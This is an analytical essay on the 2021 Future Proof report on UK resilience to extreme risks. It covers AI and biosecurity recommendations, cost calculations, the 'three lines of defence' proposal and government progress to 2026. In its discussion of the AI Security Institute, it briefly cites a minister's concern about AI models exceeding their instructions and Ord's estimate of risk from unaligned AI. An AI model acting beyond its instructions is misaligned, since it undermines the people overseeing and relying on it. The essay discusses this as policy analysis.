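# The Future Proof report (2021) and the case for UK resilience to extreme risks

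## What is the Future Proof report, and what does it argue?

*Future Proof* (2021), by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, is a policy report about how the United Kingdom should prepare for global disasters. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published it on 2 June 2021, while the country was still coming out of the Covid-19 pandemic. It makes 19 recommendations to the government on biosecurity, artificial intelligence, research funding and how officials manage risk. *Future Proof* argues that catastrophes worse than Covid-19 are likely enough, and preparation cheap enough, that the government should act within a year.

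Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to human survival, the year before. Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, had been a policy adviser in the Department for International Development. Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Eight other people contributed. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all of the Oxford institute, worked on biosecurity. The AI section came from Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and Jade Leung of the AI company OpenAI. Sam Hilton and Haydn Belfield, also of the Cambridge centre, covered risk management and research funding. Most of them studied these risks for a living,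 which gave them expertise but also a stake in one of their conclusions, that the government should spend more on research into extreme risks.

Future Proof was timed to inform several government plans. In March 2021 the government had published its Integrated Review, a ten-year strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy, and promised a national resilience strategy later that year. It was also preparing an AI strategy, a review of the Biological Security Strategy, and a Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Ord and colleagues put prices on about half of their proposals with the Spending Review in mind. They welcomed the Integrated Review's attention to unlikely but catastrophic threats, but thought it "surprisingly light on AI" and were disappointed that it barely mentioned laboratory accidents and bioweapons compared with nuclear weapons.

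### Extreme risks and the government's lists

*Future Proof* uses "extreme risk" to mean a high-impact threat with global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which could cause great loss of life or value across the world, and existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Many researchers set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% or more of humanity. An existential catastrophe has no precedent in human history because it allows no meaningful recovery. The wording is close to that of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to Parliament, but the submission refers to the extinction of "earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of humanity.

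Covid-19 doesn't fit this scheme well. It killed far less than a tenth of the world's population, yet Ord and colleagues write of "the next extreme risk event" as though the pandemic had been the last one. This loose usage matters later, because they use the cost of Covid-19 to show what an extreme risk could cost.

The government assesses dangers to the UK in its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is classified. The National Risk Register is the public version, most recently published as the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score it from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the time frames as five years for accidents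 and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. Officials assess slow-moving problems, including the evolving impact of AI, in a separate analysis of chronic risks.

Ord and colleagues thought the UK was reasonably good at identifying risks by international standards, but that the NSRA handled extreme risks poorly. They thought it tended to leave out future and improbable risks, did not clearly define a reasonable worst case, and lacked a proper test of how well existing defences would hold. The first criticism still has force, because the present method excludes the unlikely extremes of every scenario, and with them most existential risks. The impact scale also fails to separate extreme risks from lesser ones. In 2026 a pandemic and a loss of drinking water both score 5, the maximum. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar scale. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*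 (2026) gives the top score for fatalities to any event with more than 5,000 deaths, so Covid-19 and human extinction would score the same.

### Why the authors expect worse than Covid-19

Ord and colleagues concede that an extreme risk will probably not materialise in any one year. They are concerned with the odds over the lifetimes of people now alive and of their children and grandchildren. They cite Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. If the risk is constant through the century, that is about 0.18% a year, or roughly 14% over an eighty-year life.

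Ord reprints the breakdown in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management* (2021), a working paper that is the basis for much of the report's chapter on government. He puts the risk at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals differ from those of the people it affects, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. His estimates are 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. He assigns most of the remaining risk to human-made dangers that he does not specify or that nobody has yet foreseen. These estimates are the basis for the report's claim that humanity has had more to fear from itself than from nature since the first atomic bomb.

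These figures are Ord's judgements. In the working paper he writes that he "calculates" the total, but he heads the table "Rough estimates", and the reasoning behind the entries is in the book. No track record exists to calibrate the estimates because the event has never happened, and the largest are for the technologies with the least history. The obvious objection is that policy should not rest on such numbers. Ord and Dannreuther offered something like a reply in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, where they call one in six "one rough estimate" and say the risk is unsustainable if the figure is "even roughly right".

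How well that reply works depends on which number a sceptic doubts. Without unaligned AI, the other risks in Ord's table still combine to about 1 in 11, if they are independent. If every estimate is ten times too high, the total is 1 in 60 over a century, which is still a high risk of human extinction. The reply won't persuade someone who thinks Ord's estimates are a thousand times too high, and nothing in the table can settle whether they are. The estimates do show why a five-year register has trouble with such dangers. Ord's 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI over a century comes to about 0.5% over five years, which would place it in the second-lowest of the Register's five likelihood bands.

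Future Proof argues that governments habitually "fight the last war" when choosing what to prepare for. It says that before Covid-19, the Register put deaths from an emerging infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100, and the plan for pandemic influenza made no provision for a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has since released an official-sensitive assessment that gave a similar figure of at most 200 deaths, based on the global experience of SARS, an earlier coronavirus. Ord gives the older example of volcanic ash, which officials added to the national assessment in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was likely.

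It is easy to read too much into the figure of 100 deaths, because the government was already concerned about pandemics. Influenza had topped its list of concerns since the swine flu of 2009, and the 2019 Global Health Security Index placed the UK among the best-prepared countries in the world. Officials expected a large pandemic, but of the wrong virus. According to the same working paper, countries that had lived through SARS had better plans for Covid-19. They too had prepared for their last epidemic, and the next one happened to resemble it. This evidence supports a warning against planning around one pathogen. Extending that warning to AI or a failure of the electrical grid requires Ord's estimates or something like them.

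Ord and colleagues also argue that public attention will fade after Covid-19. They compare the national mood to an immune response, which is strong at first and then weakens, and they want lasting protections in place before that happens. They support this with an analogy rather than measurements, but Ord notes a similar pattern in finance, where governments often tighten the rules after a crisis and loosen them before the next. This worry explains the twelve-month timetable and some features of the proposals that would otherwise seem odd, such as an endowment to shield a new institute from future budget cuts.

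### Why AI and biosecurity

Future Proof acknowledges that climate change and nuclear weapons are also extreme risks, but says it concentrates on AI and biosecurity because they "receive much less attention in policy circles". Ord's table would also support this choice, since unaligned AI and engineered pandemics together make up about 70% of the risk in it, but Future Proof does not give that as a reason.

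Ord and colleagues rated each policy area green, amber or red to show where attention was lacking. Green means the area was already an extensive focus of government policy compared with other areas, amber means it had limited focus, and red means the government almost entirely neglected it.

| Policy area | Government focus, 2021 | Recommendations | With a price | Yearly cost of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
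| Biosecurity | Amber/red | 4 | 3 | £2.0m, plus £3m once |
| Artificial intelligence | Amber | 5 | 3 | £2.3m |
| Risk management | Amber | 6 | 3 | £14.1m |
| Research funding | Green/amber | 4 | 1 | £35.0m |

The ratings are the authors' opinion of how much attention each area gets, not of how dangerous it is or how good the work is. Oddly, about two-thirds of the priced spending is in the area with the best rating, while biosecurity, which has the worst, has the smallest yearly sum. This is partly because of which proposals were priced. Computing power for AI researchers accounts for the whole £35 million, while screening orders for synthetic DNA, perhaps the most important biosecurity proposal, has no price.

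### The insurance argument in numbers

The last step is the most likely to persuade a Treasury official. Ord and colleagues describe their programme as an insurance policy that would cost "in the tens of millions", compared with a pandemic bill of over £300 billion in 2020 alone. They don't total their costs or work out how effective the spending would have to be to be worthwhile, so the calculations below do both using their figures.

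The priced items come to about £53.4 million a year, plus £3 million once for a prize. Spending of this kind pays for itself when

reduction in the yearly chance of the loss × size of the loss ≥ yearly cost.

The exact figure behind the report's "over £300 billion" loss is £339 billion. For a loss of that size, the programme breaks even if the reduction is at least 53.4 ÷ 339,000, or about 0.016 percentage points a year, which is equivalent to preventing one Covid-sized loss in about 6,300 years.

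That threshold is low. The UK Government now puts the likelihood of a pandemic with catastrophic impact at between 5% and 25% over five years, or roughly 1% to 5.6% a year. If such a pandemic costs as much as Covid-19 did, the programme would have to reduce the existing risk by between 0.3% and 1.5%. It could also meet the threshold by making a pandemic slightly less expensive rather than less likely.

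The estimated yearly cost is less precise than it looks. Nine recommendations have no price, and some of them, such as more public money for AI safety and biosecurity research, would clearly raise the total. Some other costs are counted twice. The £8.3 million for new risk-management bodies appears to be the £8.26 million that Ord sets out in the working paper, which includes a £4.14 million fund for carrying out other recommendations. At least £2.5 million of that fund would go on tracking AI progress, recruiting AI experts and appointing a biosecurity liaison officer, and *Future Proof* prices all three again as separate items. Removing the overlap lowers the yearly total to about £50.9 million and barely changes the threshold.

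The £339 billion is the difference between two forecasts of the 2020/21 deficit, £55 billion in March 2020 and £394 billion that November. The Institute for Government's *The cost of coronavirus*, the source of the figure, attributes £244 billion of the rise to government measures such as the furlough scheme and extra health spending. The £339 billion leaves out the deaths. It also leaves out lasting economic damage, which official forecasters then expected to cost the public finances around £40 billion a year. The figure was out of date before the report appeared. In April 2021 the Office for National Statistics published its first estimate of actual borrowing, £303.1 billion. That was £61.0 billion under the November forecast, according to *Commentary on the public sector finances* (2021) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster. The new figure was still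 provisional because it did not yet include loan write-offs, according to the OBR's *Record budget deficit undershoots March 2021 forecast* (2021).

Other estimates of the loss change the threshold, but not enough to decide whether the argument holds. Taking £61 billion off the report's figure raises the threshold to about 0.019 percentage points. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, later put the cost of the government's response at £376 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *UK Government Spent £376 Billion on Covid Pandemic Response* (2022). Using that figure lowers the threshold to 0.014 percentage points. UKHSA puts the economic cost of its worst-case influenza pandemic at £1.9 trillion, which would lower the threshold to 0.003 percentage points.

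So the programme would not need to achieve much, but Ord and colleagues never estimate what it would achieve. A low threshold is no evidence that a given reform would meet it. A new office, for example, would not reduce the risk if nobody acted on its reports. The same calculation would also favour almost any £50 million pandemic scheme, so it cannot show that these 19 proposals are better than, say, a larger stockpile of protective equipment.

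Using Covid-19 to judge the whole package is also difficult because the £35 million a year for computing power is meant for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses of AI, and most of it would do little about a virus. Without it, the programme costs £18.4 million a year and the pandemic threshold drops to about 0.005 percentage points, which makes the biosecurity and risk-management proposals look even cheaper. The computing money needs a separate justification. The report gives Ord's 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI, but doesn't estimate how much £35 million a year from one country would reduce that risk.

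## What did it recommend on AI, biosecurity and research, and what has been done?

Thirteen of the 19 recommendations concern AI, biosecurity and research. The government has since spent far more in these areas than Ord and colleagues asked for, but it has been slower to restrict its own conduct or that of companies. It has paid for an AI testing institute, supercomputers and new laboratories. By late summer 2026 it was still considering a law to make DNA suppliers check their orders, and its policy on nuclear weapons did not rule out using AI in the systems that control them.

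| Proposal | Yearly cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Done, on a much larger scale |
| Bring AI experts into government | £1.5m | Partly done, mostly in one institute |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | None given | Partly done: a promise of human control |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their life | £200,000 | Partly done: rules for defence AI |
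| Redefine lethal autonomous weapons | None given | Not done as of February 2024 |
| Make one body responsible for biosecurity | £1m | Partly done: central coordination, many owners |
| Offer a prize for clinical metagenomics | £3m, once | No prize in the 2026 progress report, but the NHS uses the technology |
| Set up a biosecurity council and liaison officer | £1m | Partly done: an advisory panel |
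| Screen all DNA synthesis | None given | Partly done: voluntary guidance |
| Give researchers free computing power | £35m | Done, for a wider range of research |
| Fund more AI safety research | None given | Done |
| Fund more applied biosecurity research | None given | Done |
| Improve long-term forecasting | None given | Unclear |

A proposal counts as "done" here if the government carried it out or did something larger with the same purpose, whether or not the report influenced ministers. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, gave them a reason to worry about AI independently of the report.

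### Artificial intelligence

Ord and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse covers unethical uses, such as faking videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They become more serious as people connect AI to vehicles and energy systems. Structural risks arise when widespread AI changes a society's institutions and incentives. It could quickly put many people out of work, or concentrate power in a few companies and states. These risks need different remedies. Stress-testing may catch a faulty system, for example, but it won't stop someone from misusing a working one, and it does little about unemployment.

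Future Proof discusses unaligned AI, which accounts for most of the risk in Ord's own estimates, only after these categories. It fits best under accidents. The report cites a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2040, but none of its five AI recommendations deals directly with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The report puts alignment under research funding instead.

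The government expressed a similar concern within four months. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The government attached no budget to the statement, and the institution that now works on the problem was set up two years later.

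That institution also carries out the first recommendation. Ord and colleagues wanted £600,000 a year to measure progress in AI and anticipate its effects, because they feared that the government would otherwise react too late. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and later the AI Security Institute (AISI). The first £100 million would have funded the original proposal for more than 160 years, although AISI has a much wider job. It tests leading models, often before release, and publishes what it finds. In one comparison, AISI found that the best openly available models matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This measure is useful to governments because it indicates roughly how long a dangerous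 ability will stay behind a company's controls.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They say its main weakness is that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it depends on their goodwill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, that testing was good but "clearly insufficient". But he was more worried about cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, and models exceeding their instructions than about extinction, which he thought required a long chain of assumptions. The government has therefore built a larger institution than Ord and colleagues proposed, though its AI minister does not fully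 share their view of the worst case.

To increase expertise in AI, *Future Proof* proposed a £1.5 million scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists with members of Congress. It would have put specialists in Parliament and the civil service, created technical posts in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, and paid for existing officials to train in AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since recruited many skilled people despite paying less than the private sector. One of them, Jade Leung, helped write the report's AI section. The government announced her promotion in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But a strong central institute only partly meets the proposal, which was meant to help ordinary departments judge the systems they buy and use. Responsibility for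 AI has since become more centralised, with AISI and AI strategy moving to the Cabinet Office alongside a new AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

The three remaining AI proposals are mainly about defence. Ord and colleagues wanted the UK to promise credibly that it would not put AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to receive warnings and give orders about nuclear weapons. Citing past nuclear near misses, they argued that automation would make an accidental launch more likely without a matching benefit. They also wanted the UK to renounce cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems, even to gather intelligence, and to seek an international agreement.

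In June 2022, the Ministry of Defence made a narrower promise to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The same year, the UK joined the United States and France in promising human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. These promises rule out letting a machine decide to launch, but they still allow AI to analyse the warning data that a prime minister would rely on, which could lead to a false alarm. The ministry may have chosen the weaker promise partly because a complete ban would be harder to define and verify, particularly once AI is part of ordinary software.

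Future Proof proposed a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which would have cost almost nothing to adopt. The Ministry of Defence's existing definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and act to bring about a desired state. Ord and colleagues thought this so close to human-level intelligence that no system in development could meet it. A drone that picked and attacked its own targets might not count as autonomous, so British diplomats could oppose autonomous weapons without opposing any system in development. In 2022 the ministry adopted a different test and opposed weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, but it still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt one, and the government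 declined two months later.

Stress-testing was the cheapest of the costed proposals, at £200,000 a year. Friendly hackers with an incentive to expose faults rather than hide them would attack computer and AI systems at every stage from development to retirement. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI that covers systems throughout their life. AISI's tests of commercial models are useful, but a model that passes them may still fail once an engineer has connected it to a radar or a drone. The proposed budget looks low, since £200,000 would pay for perhaps two or three specialists.

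### Biosecurity

Ord and colleagues feared accidental and deliberate pandemics more than natural ones, so they wanted a single body to be accountable for all biological threats, at a cost of £1 million a year. They preferred a National Centre for Biosecurity that would counter biological weapons, develop defences, promote responsible biotechnology and train specialists, but would also have accepted giving the job to the then newly created UKHSA.

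The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) instead created the role of a dedicated minister, who would report regularly to Parliament. The Cabinet Office coordinates the strategy, and senior officials from across government meet every quarter. Responsibility for the results is still spread widely. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the progress report for July 2025 to July 2026, divides 15 intended outcomes among nine departments and agencies, with the Cabinet Office leading on four. One of the nine was the technology department, which was responsible for DNA synthesis screening. The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since disbanded it.

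The government is now building a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which has a very similar name to the centre the report proposed. The network will cost over £1.83 billion, including £1 billion for an animal and plant health site at Weybridge and £580 million for a defence laboratory at Porton Down. Its centres are for studying pathogens and don't give one body responsibility for preparedness. Their cost is also far higher than the report's estimate. If the spending is spread over ten years and a pandemic costs the £339 billion that *Future Proof* attributes to Covid-19, the centres would have to cut the yearly chance of a pandemic by about 0.054 percentage points to pay for themselves. That threshold is still low, though it is more than three times the one for the report's entire package.

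The report warned against planning for one virus, and the government has changed course. Its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, used an invented enterovirus rather than influenza or a coronavirus. Enteroviruses can cause meningitis and paralysis. Officials are also preparing plans for all five main routes of transmission.

Future Proof proposed a £3 million prize for a way to use metagenomic sequencing in ordinary medicine. The method reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens, so a doctor doesn't need to guess the disease before ordering the test. Ord and colleagues think it would have shown at once that the virus behind Covid-19 was a new relative of SARS. The sequencing would cost about £100 a sample, but software was still needed to turn the raw data into something a doctor could use. The prize would go to the first group to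 build it. According to Future Proof, prizes tend to be about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, partly because contestants overestimate their chances of winning.

The progress report mentions no such prize. The closest is a £2 million competition for biosecurity inventions, but it funds the winners' future work, so the government bears the cost if the work fails. The technology has advanced anyway. By July 2026, the health service had 18 sites setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness, up from 10 but short of the 30 it had aimed for. The tests take an average of seven hours to produce a diagnosis, compared with two or three days for standard tests. In a winter pilot of about 900 samples, the national system for analysing the data found a suspected cause of disease in over 90%. This is good evidence that the method works on patients with familiar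 infections, but weaker evidence of how soon the network would detect a new pathogen, which also depends on whether an early patient reaches a participating hospital.

Ord and colleagues also proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where government, universities and businesses would develop policy together, and an officer to connect biologists with the police and intelligence agencies. They reasoned that the same techniques can be used for both medicine and terrorism, and that the people who understand the science rarely work with those who investigate attacks. The council and the officer would together have cost £1 million a year, but neither appears in the 2026 progress report. An expert panel on responsible innovation does some of the council's work, and a consortium on microbial forensics brings government laboratories together with universities and industry.

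The last biosecurity proposal was to screen orders for DNA. Scientists can send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Screening means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Ord and colleagues wanted every supplier to do this, including those abroad that sell to British customers. They also wanted rules for the machines that make DNA, because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need a supplier. They would have accepted self-regulation if it covered everyone, and otherwise wanted the UK to push for laws at home and abroad.

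In October 2024 the government published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, for everyone who buys or supplies synthetic DNA in the UK. A government spokesperson quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) said that only one other country had published such guidance earlier. But the guidance is voluntary, so someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't check its customers. The government has surveyed how widely companies follow the guidance, but the progress report gives no figures.

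In July 2026 the government planned to decide within a year whether to make the guidance binding. By August, according to The Star, ministers were considering changing existing law to require laboratories to verify their customers and report worrying orders. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has kept pressing the government and published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025. The technology department invited the think tank to present the analysis, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). A British law would still leave gaps unless other countries where companies make DNA adopted similar rules.

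### Research

In *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*, Ord, Mercer and colleagues support the general case for research with Ord's estimate that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream. The comparison shows that the field was small, but not how much extra spending would achieve.

The £35 million a year for computing power was meant for researchers outside the big AI companies. Modern AI research needs large numbers of specialised chips, which universities and charities could rarely afford. Ord and colleagues thought this had pushed research towards short-term aims. They proposed free or subsidised computing for work on safety, for uses such as medicine and cutting carbon emissions, and for outside scrutiny of commercial systems.

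The government's AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, now provides something similar. In November 2023 the government raised its budget to £300 million, enough to pay for more than eight years of the proposed fund. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025, and the government has promised to expand total capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Ord and colleagues were worried that spending on making AI more capable far exceeded spending on making it safe. The resource helps safety researchers, and AISI gets priority access, but it may not narrow that gap because it serves AI research in general.

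Future Proof also recommended more funding for four kinds of technical safety research: alignment, robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and assurance (evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system when the stakes are high). It suggested the newly announced Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as one possible funder. ARIA later committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and in July 2025 AISI and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

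These are large increases from a low base, but the problem remains unsolved. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Future Proof called for research into biosecurity technologies that are both fast and effective. During Covid-19, lockdowns were quick to introduce but blunt, and effective vaccines took about a year. The report also urged more caution over "gain-of-function" experiments, which make pathogens more dangerous to study them. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has since updated what it expects of scientists whose work others could misuse.

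The most direct attempt to close the gap is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit organisation that will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its advertised funding is up to £300 million, of which only £100 million is public money. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and credits for its models, along with access to the most capable relevant ones, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Because the companies are contributing largely their own products, the value of their share depends on how much the Lab uses those products. Like AISI, the Lab will depend on cooperation from companies whose technology is part of the risk.

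The last recommendation was to improve long-term forecasting. Ord and colleagues wanted officials to make numerical predictions that others could check later, and to learn from forecasting tournaments like those developed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They suggested building on Cosmic Bazaar, the civil service's internal forecasting platform. It is unclear how far the government has gone, and the recommendation included no budget or target to judge progress against. Forecasts of catastrophes would also be difficult to score. If an official gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year and it doesn't happen, we learn almost nothing about whether 1% was right. Forecasts of smaller steps, such as when a freely available AI model will match today's best at hacking, would give quicker feedback, and AISI already collects the measurements needed to check them.

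## How would its "three lines of defence" for extreme risks work?

Forecasts are useful only if somebody in government has to act on them. Future Proof argued that this responsibility was too weak for extreme risks and recommended that the government adopt the "three lines of defence" model from industry. Under this model, one body is responsible for managing a risk day to day, a second checks that work, and a third audits the whole arrangement from outside. Banks have used the model for about two decades, but applying it to ministers raises problems that banks don't have.

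### Faults in the existing system

The NSRA tended to leave out risks that were unlikely or whose likelihood was hard to estimate. It also covered only about the next two years, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A danger that grows as technology improves, such as unaligned AI, would hardly show up in an assessment of so short a period.

In his working paper, Ord reproduces research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who found that officials based their descriptions of risks on what they considered reasonable to plan for. This is nearly circular, because the descriptions are supposed to help the government decide what to plan for. An official who thinks a month-long blackout is too extreme to prepare for can write a scenario in which power returns within days, which makes the existing plan look adequate.

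The lack of a proper vulnerability test matters because, of two equally likely and equally harmful events, the country is much safer from the one it has a tested plan for. Ord and colleagues wanted a separate vulnerability rating that accounted for existing protections, the government's ability to manage the crisis, the extent to which the threat is external, and how fast it would strike.

The three lines are mainly meant to ensure that departments' plans are adequate, which a better assessment alone would not do. According to Hilton and Baylon, the government had no set process, body of experts or oversight mechanism for this. For example, no one outside the responsible department had the job of asking why the influenza plan left out a lockdown.

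### The design

| Line | Body | Staff | Yearly cost | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight Risk Ownership Units | 24 | £2.08m | Manage risks inside departments |
| Second | Office of Risk Management | 11 | £999,000 | Assign risks and check plans |
| Third | National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.02m | Assess risks independently and audit the government |

Each unit would have two to six officials. Ord proposes separate units for AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, risk management and international work. The climate unit, for example, would focus on warming of more than six degrees, to which he gives a roughly 5% chance. The units would belong to their departments, whose ministers would remain accountable for the risks.

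A Chief Risk Officer would run the Office of Risk Management, with the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. Ord wanted someone very senior, with a good deal of political independence. He wanted the Office to grow out of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then coordinated emergency planning, but ideally to be a public body at arm's length from ministers. It is hard to see how it could be both. In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Ord gave the same job to a Deputy National Security Adviser, who would also take over the NSRA. That person would be close to the people who handle security crises, but probably less independent of them.

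The National Extreme Risks Institute would be outside government and accountable to Parliament. Its staff would have security clearance so that they could read the classified assessments they were criticising. They would make their own assessments of extreme risks, red-team departments' plans and identify dangers that no minister was clearly responsible for. They would also publish a report alongside each NSRA and Spending Review. *Future Proof* cites Switzerland, where an independent institute gives the government a second view of national risks. At a 3% return, the Institute would need an endowment of about £34 million to produce the £1.02 million a year, and *Future Proof* doesn't include the endowment in its costs.

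An Oversight Committee would connect the three bodies. The Chief Risk Officer would report to its chair and to the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. Similarly, risk chiefs in companies often report to both the chief executive and an independent chair of the board's risk committee. *Future Proof* suggests that the Institute's head or a parliamentarian could chair the Oversight Committee. A parliamentarian seems the better choice, because otherwise the Institute would be auditing work that its own head had supervised.

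### An example: failure of the electricity grid

Ord and colleagues warn that a long grid failure would spoil food and medicine, cut off communications and stop the distribution of fuel and clean water. Under their plan, a unit of two officials, probably in what was then the business and energy department, would be responsible for this risk. The unit would prepare for solar storms, severe weather, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks.

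Suppose their plan relies on hospitals running diesel generators until the power returns. An official in the Office of Risk Management, who would cover both the grid and international policy, might point out that fuel pumps need electricity too. The Office would rate the country as highly vulnerable, and the Chief Risk Officer would ask the minister for a better plan. Other ministers might be responsible for keeping water and telephone networks running. The Institute's grid expert would assess the danger separately, and the Institute could tell Parliament if the minister or the Chief Risk Officer had neglected the problem.

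On Ord's figures, these posts would cost about £300,000 a year, counting half the cost of the shared one. That would pay for the equivalent of three and a half people to scrutinise the grid, but not for spare transformers or backup power. The minister would still have to find the money for that equipment or make the electricity companies pay for it.

### What it would cost

Ord gives a total of £4.12 million a year for the three lines, slightly more than the sum of his separate figures. The rest of his £8.26 million is the Chief Risk Officer's £4.14 million fund for carrying out recommendations, and he is inconsistent about whether that fund is annual. In the summary of his working paper, he uses "annually" only for the three lines, but in a later section he applies it to the fund as well. Over five years, the whole scheme would cost about £41 million if the fund is annual and £25 million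 if it is paid once. The fund is more likely to be annual, because it would mostly pay salaries and *Future Proof* gives £8.3 million as a yearly cost.

The fund includes the red team, the stress-testing of AI systems and a small version of the Defence Software Safety Authority, all of which *Future Proof* prices separately. Only £101,000 of the fund, for guidance and training on AI cybersecurity, is not priced elsewhere in the report. Counting each item once lowers the yearly total for the report's priced recommendations from £50.9 million to about £49.4 million.

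### Would it work in government?

British civil servants answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament. A Chief Risk Officer who holds ministers to account would partly reverse that relationship. *Future Proof* lets this official assign a risk but specifies no penalty for a minister who then neglects it. Ord relies on the officer's seniority and on "strong and vocal support" from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary. This is a weakness, because the scheme is meant to survive a loss of political interest, and the Chief Risk Officer would need that interest to be effective. Parliament is a more durable source of pressure. Ord and colleagues also wanted a law requiring each new government to set out a long-term strategy, including for extreme risks, with annual reviews and a select committee to monitor progress.

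*Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) describes a more modest role. The Government Actuary's Department wrote it after two parliamentary committees called for such a post. The Chief Risk Officer would not manage any risks. Each department's Accounting Officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, would keep final responsibility for them. The appointment could help keep attention on resilience, but society would still have to decide which risks to prepare for, how much resilience to buy and who should pay. This seems right, because an official can show that the plan for the grid is inadequate, but whether to raise electricity bills to improve it is a political choice.

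Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that their structure would create another silo. They reply that the main problem is unclear accountability rather than poor coordination, and that without a Chief Risk Officer the government will keep putting urgent business ahead of extreme risks. The Oversight Committee is meant to keep the three bodies working together. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later compared the Chief Risk Officer to a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos as well.

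The staffing plan makes this reply less convincing. Of the 24 officials in the units, 12 would mainly coordinate with other people and eight would be heads of unit. The other four would work on particular projects, such as DNA screening or AI safety research. Five more people in the Office would spend their time coordinating with the units. *Future Proof* wants the units to cover ordinary risks as well as extreme ones, which would help keep the two from being handled separately. But two people could hardly cover both for the whole electricity grid.

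The model has a mixed record in finance. The Financial Markets Standards Board's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023) calls it "a force for good" that focused attention on checks and balances, but the model also contributed to siloed knowledge, disputed accountability and too much duplication. Companies adopted it widely after the 2008 financial crisis, yet problems continued. In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, dropped "defence" from the name and put more emphasis on cooperation. The model is standard in industry, as *Future Proof* says, but its popularity is not strong evidence that it prevents disasters.

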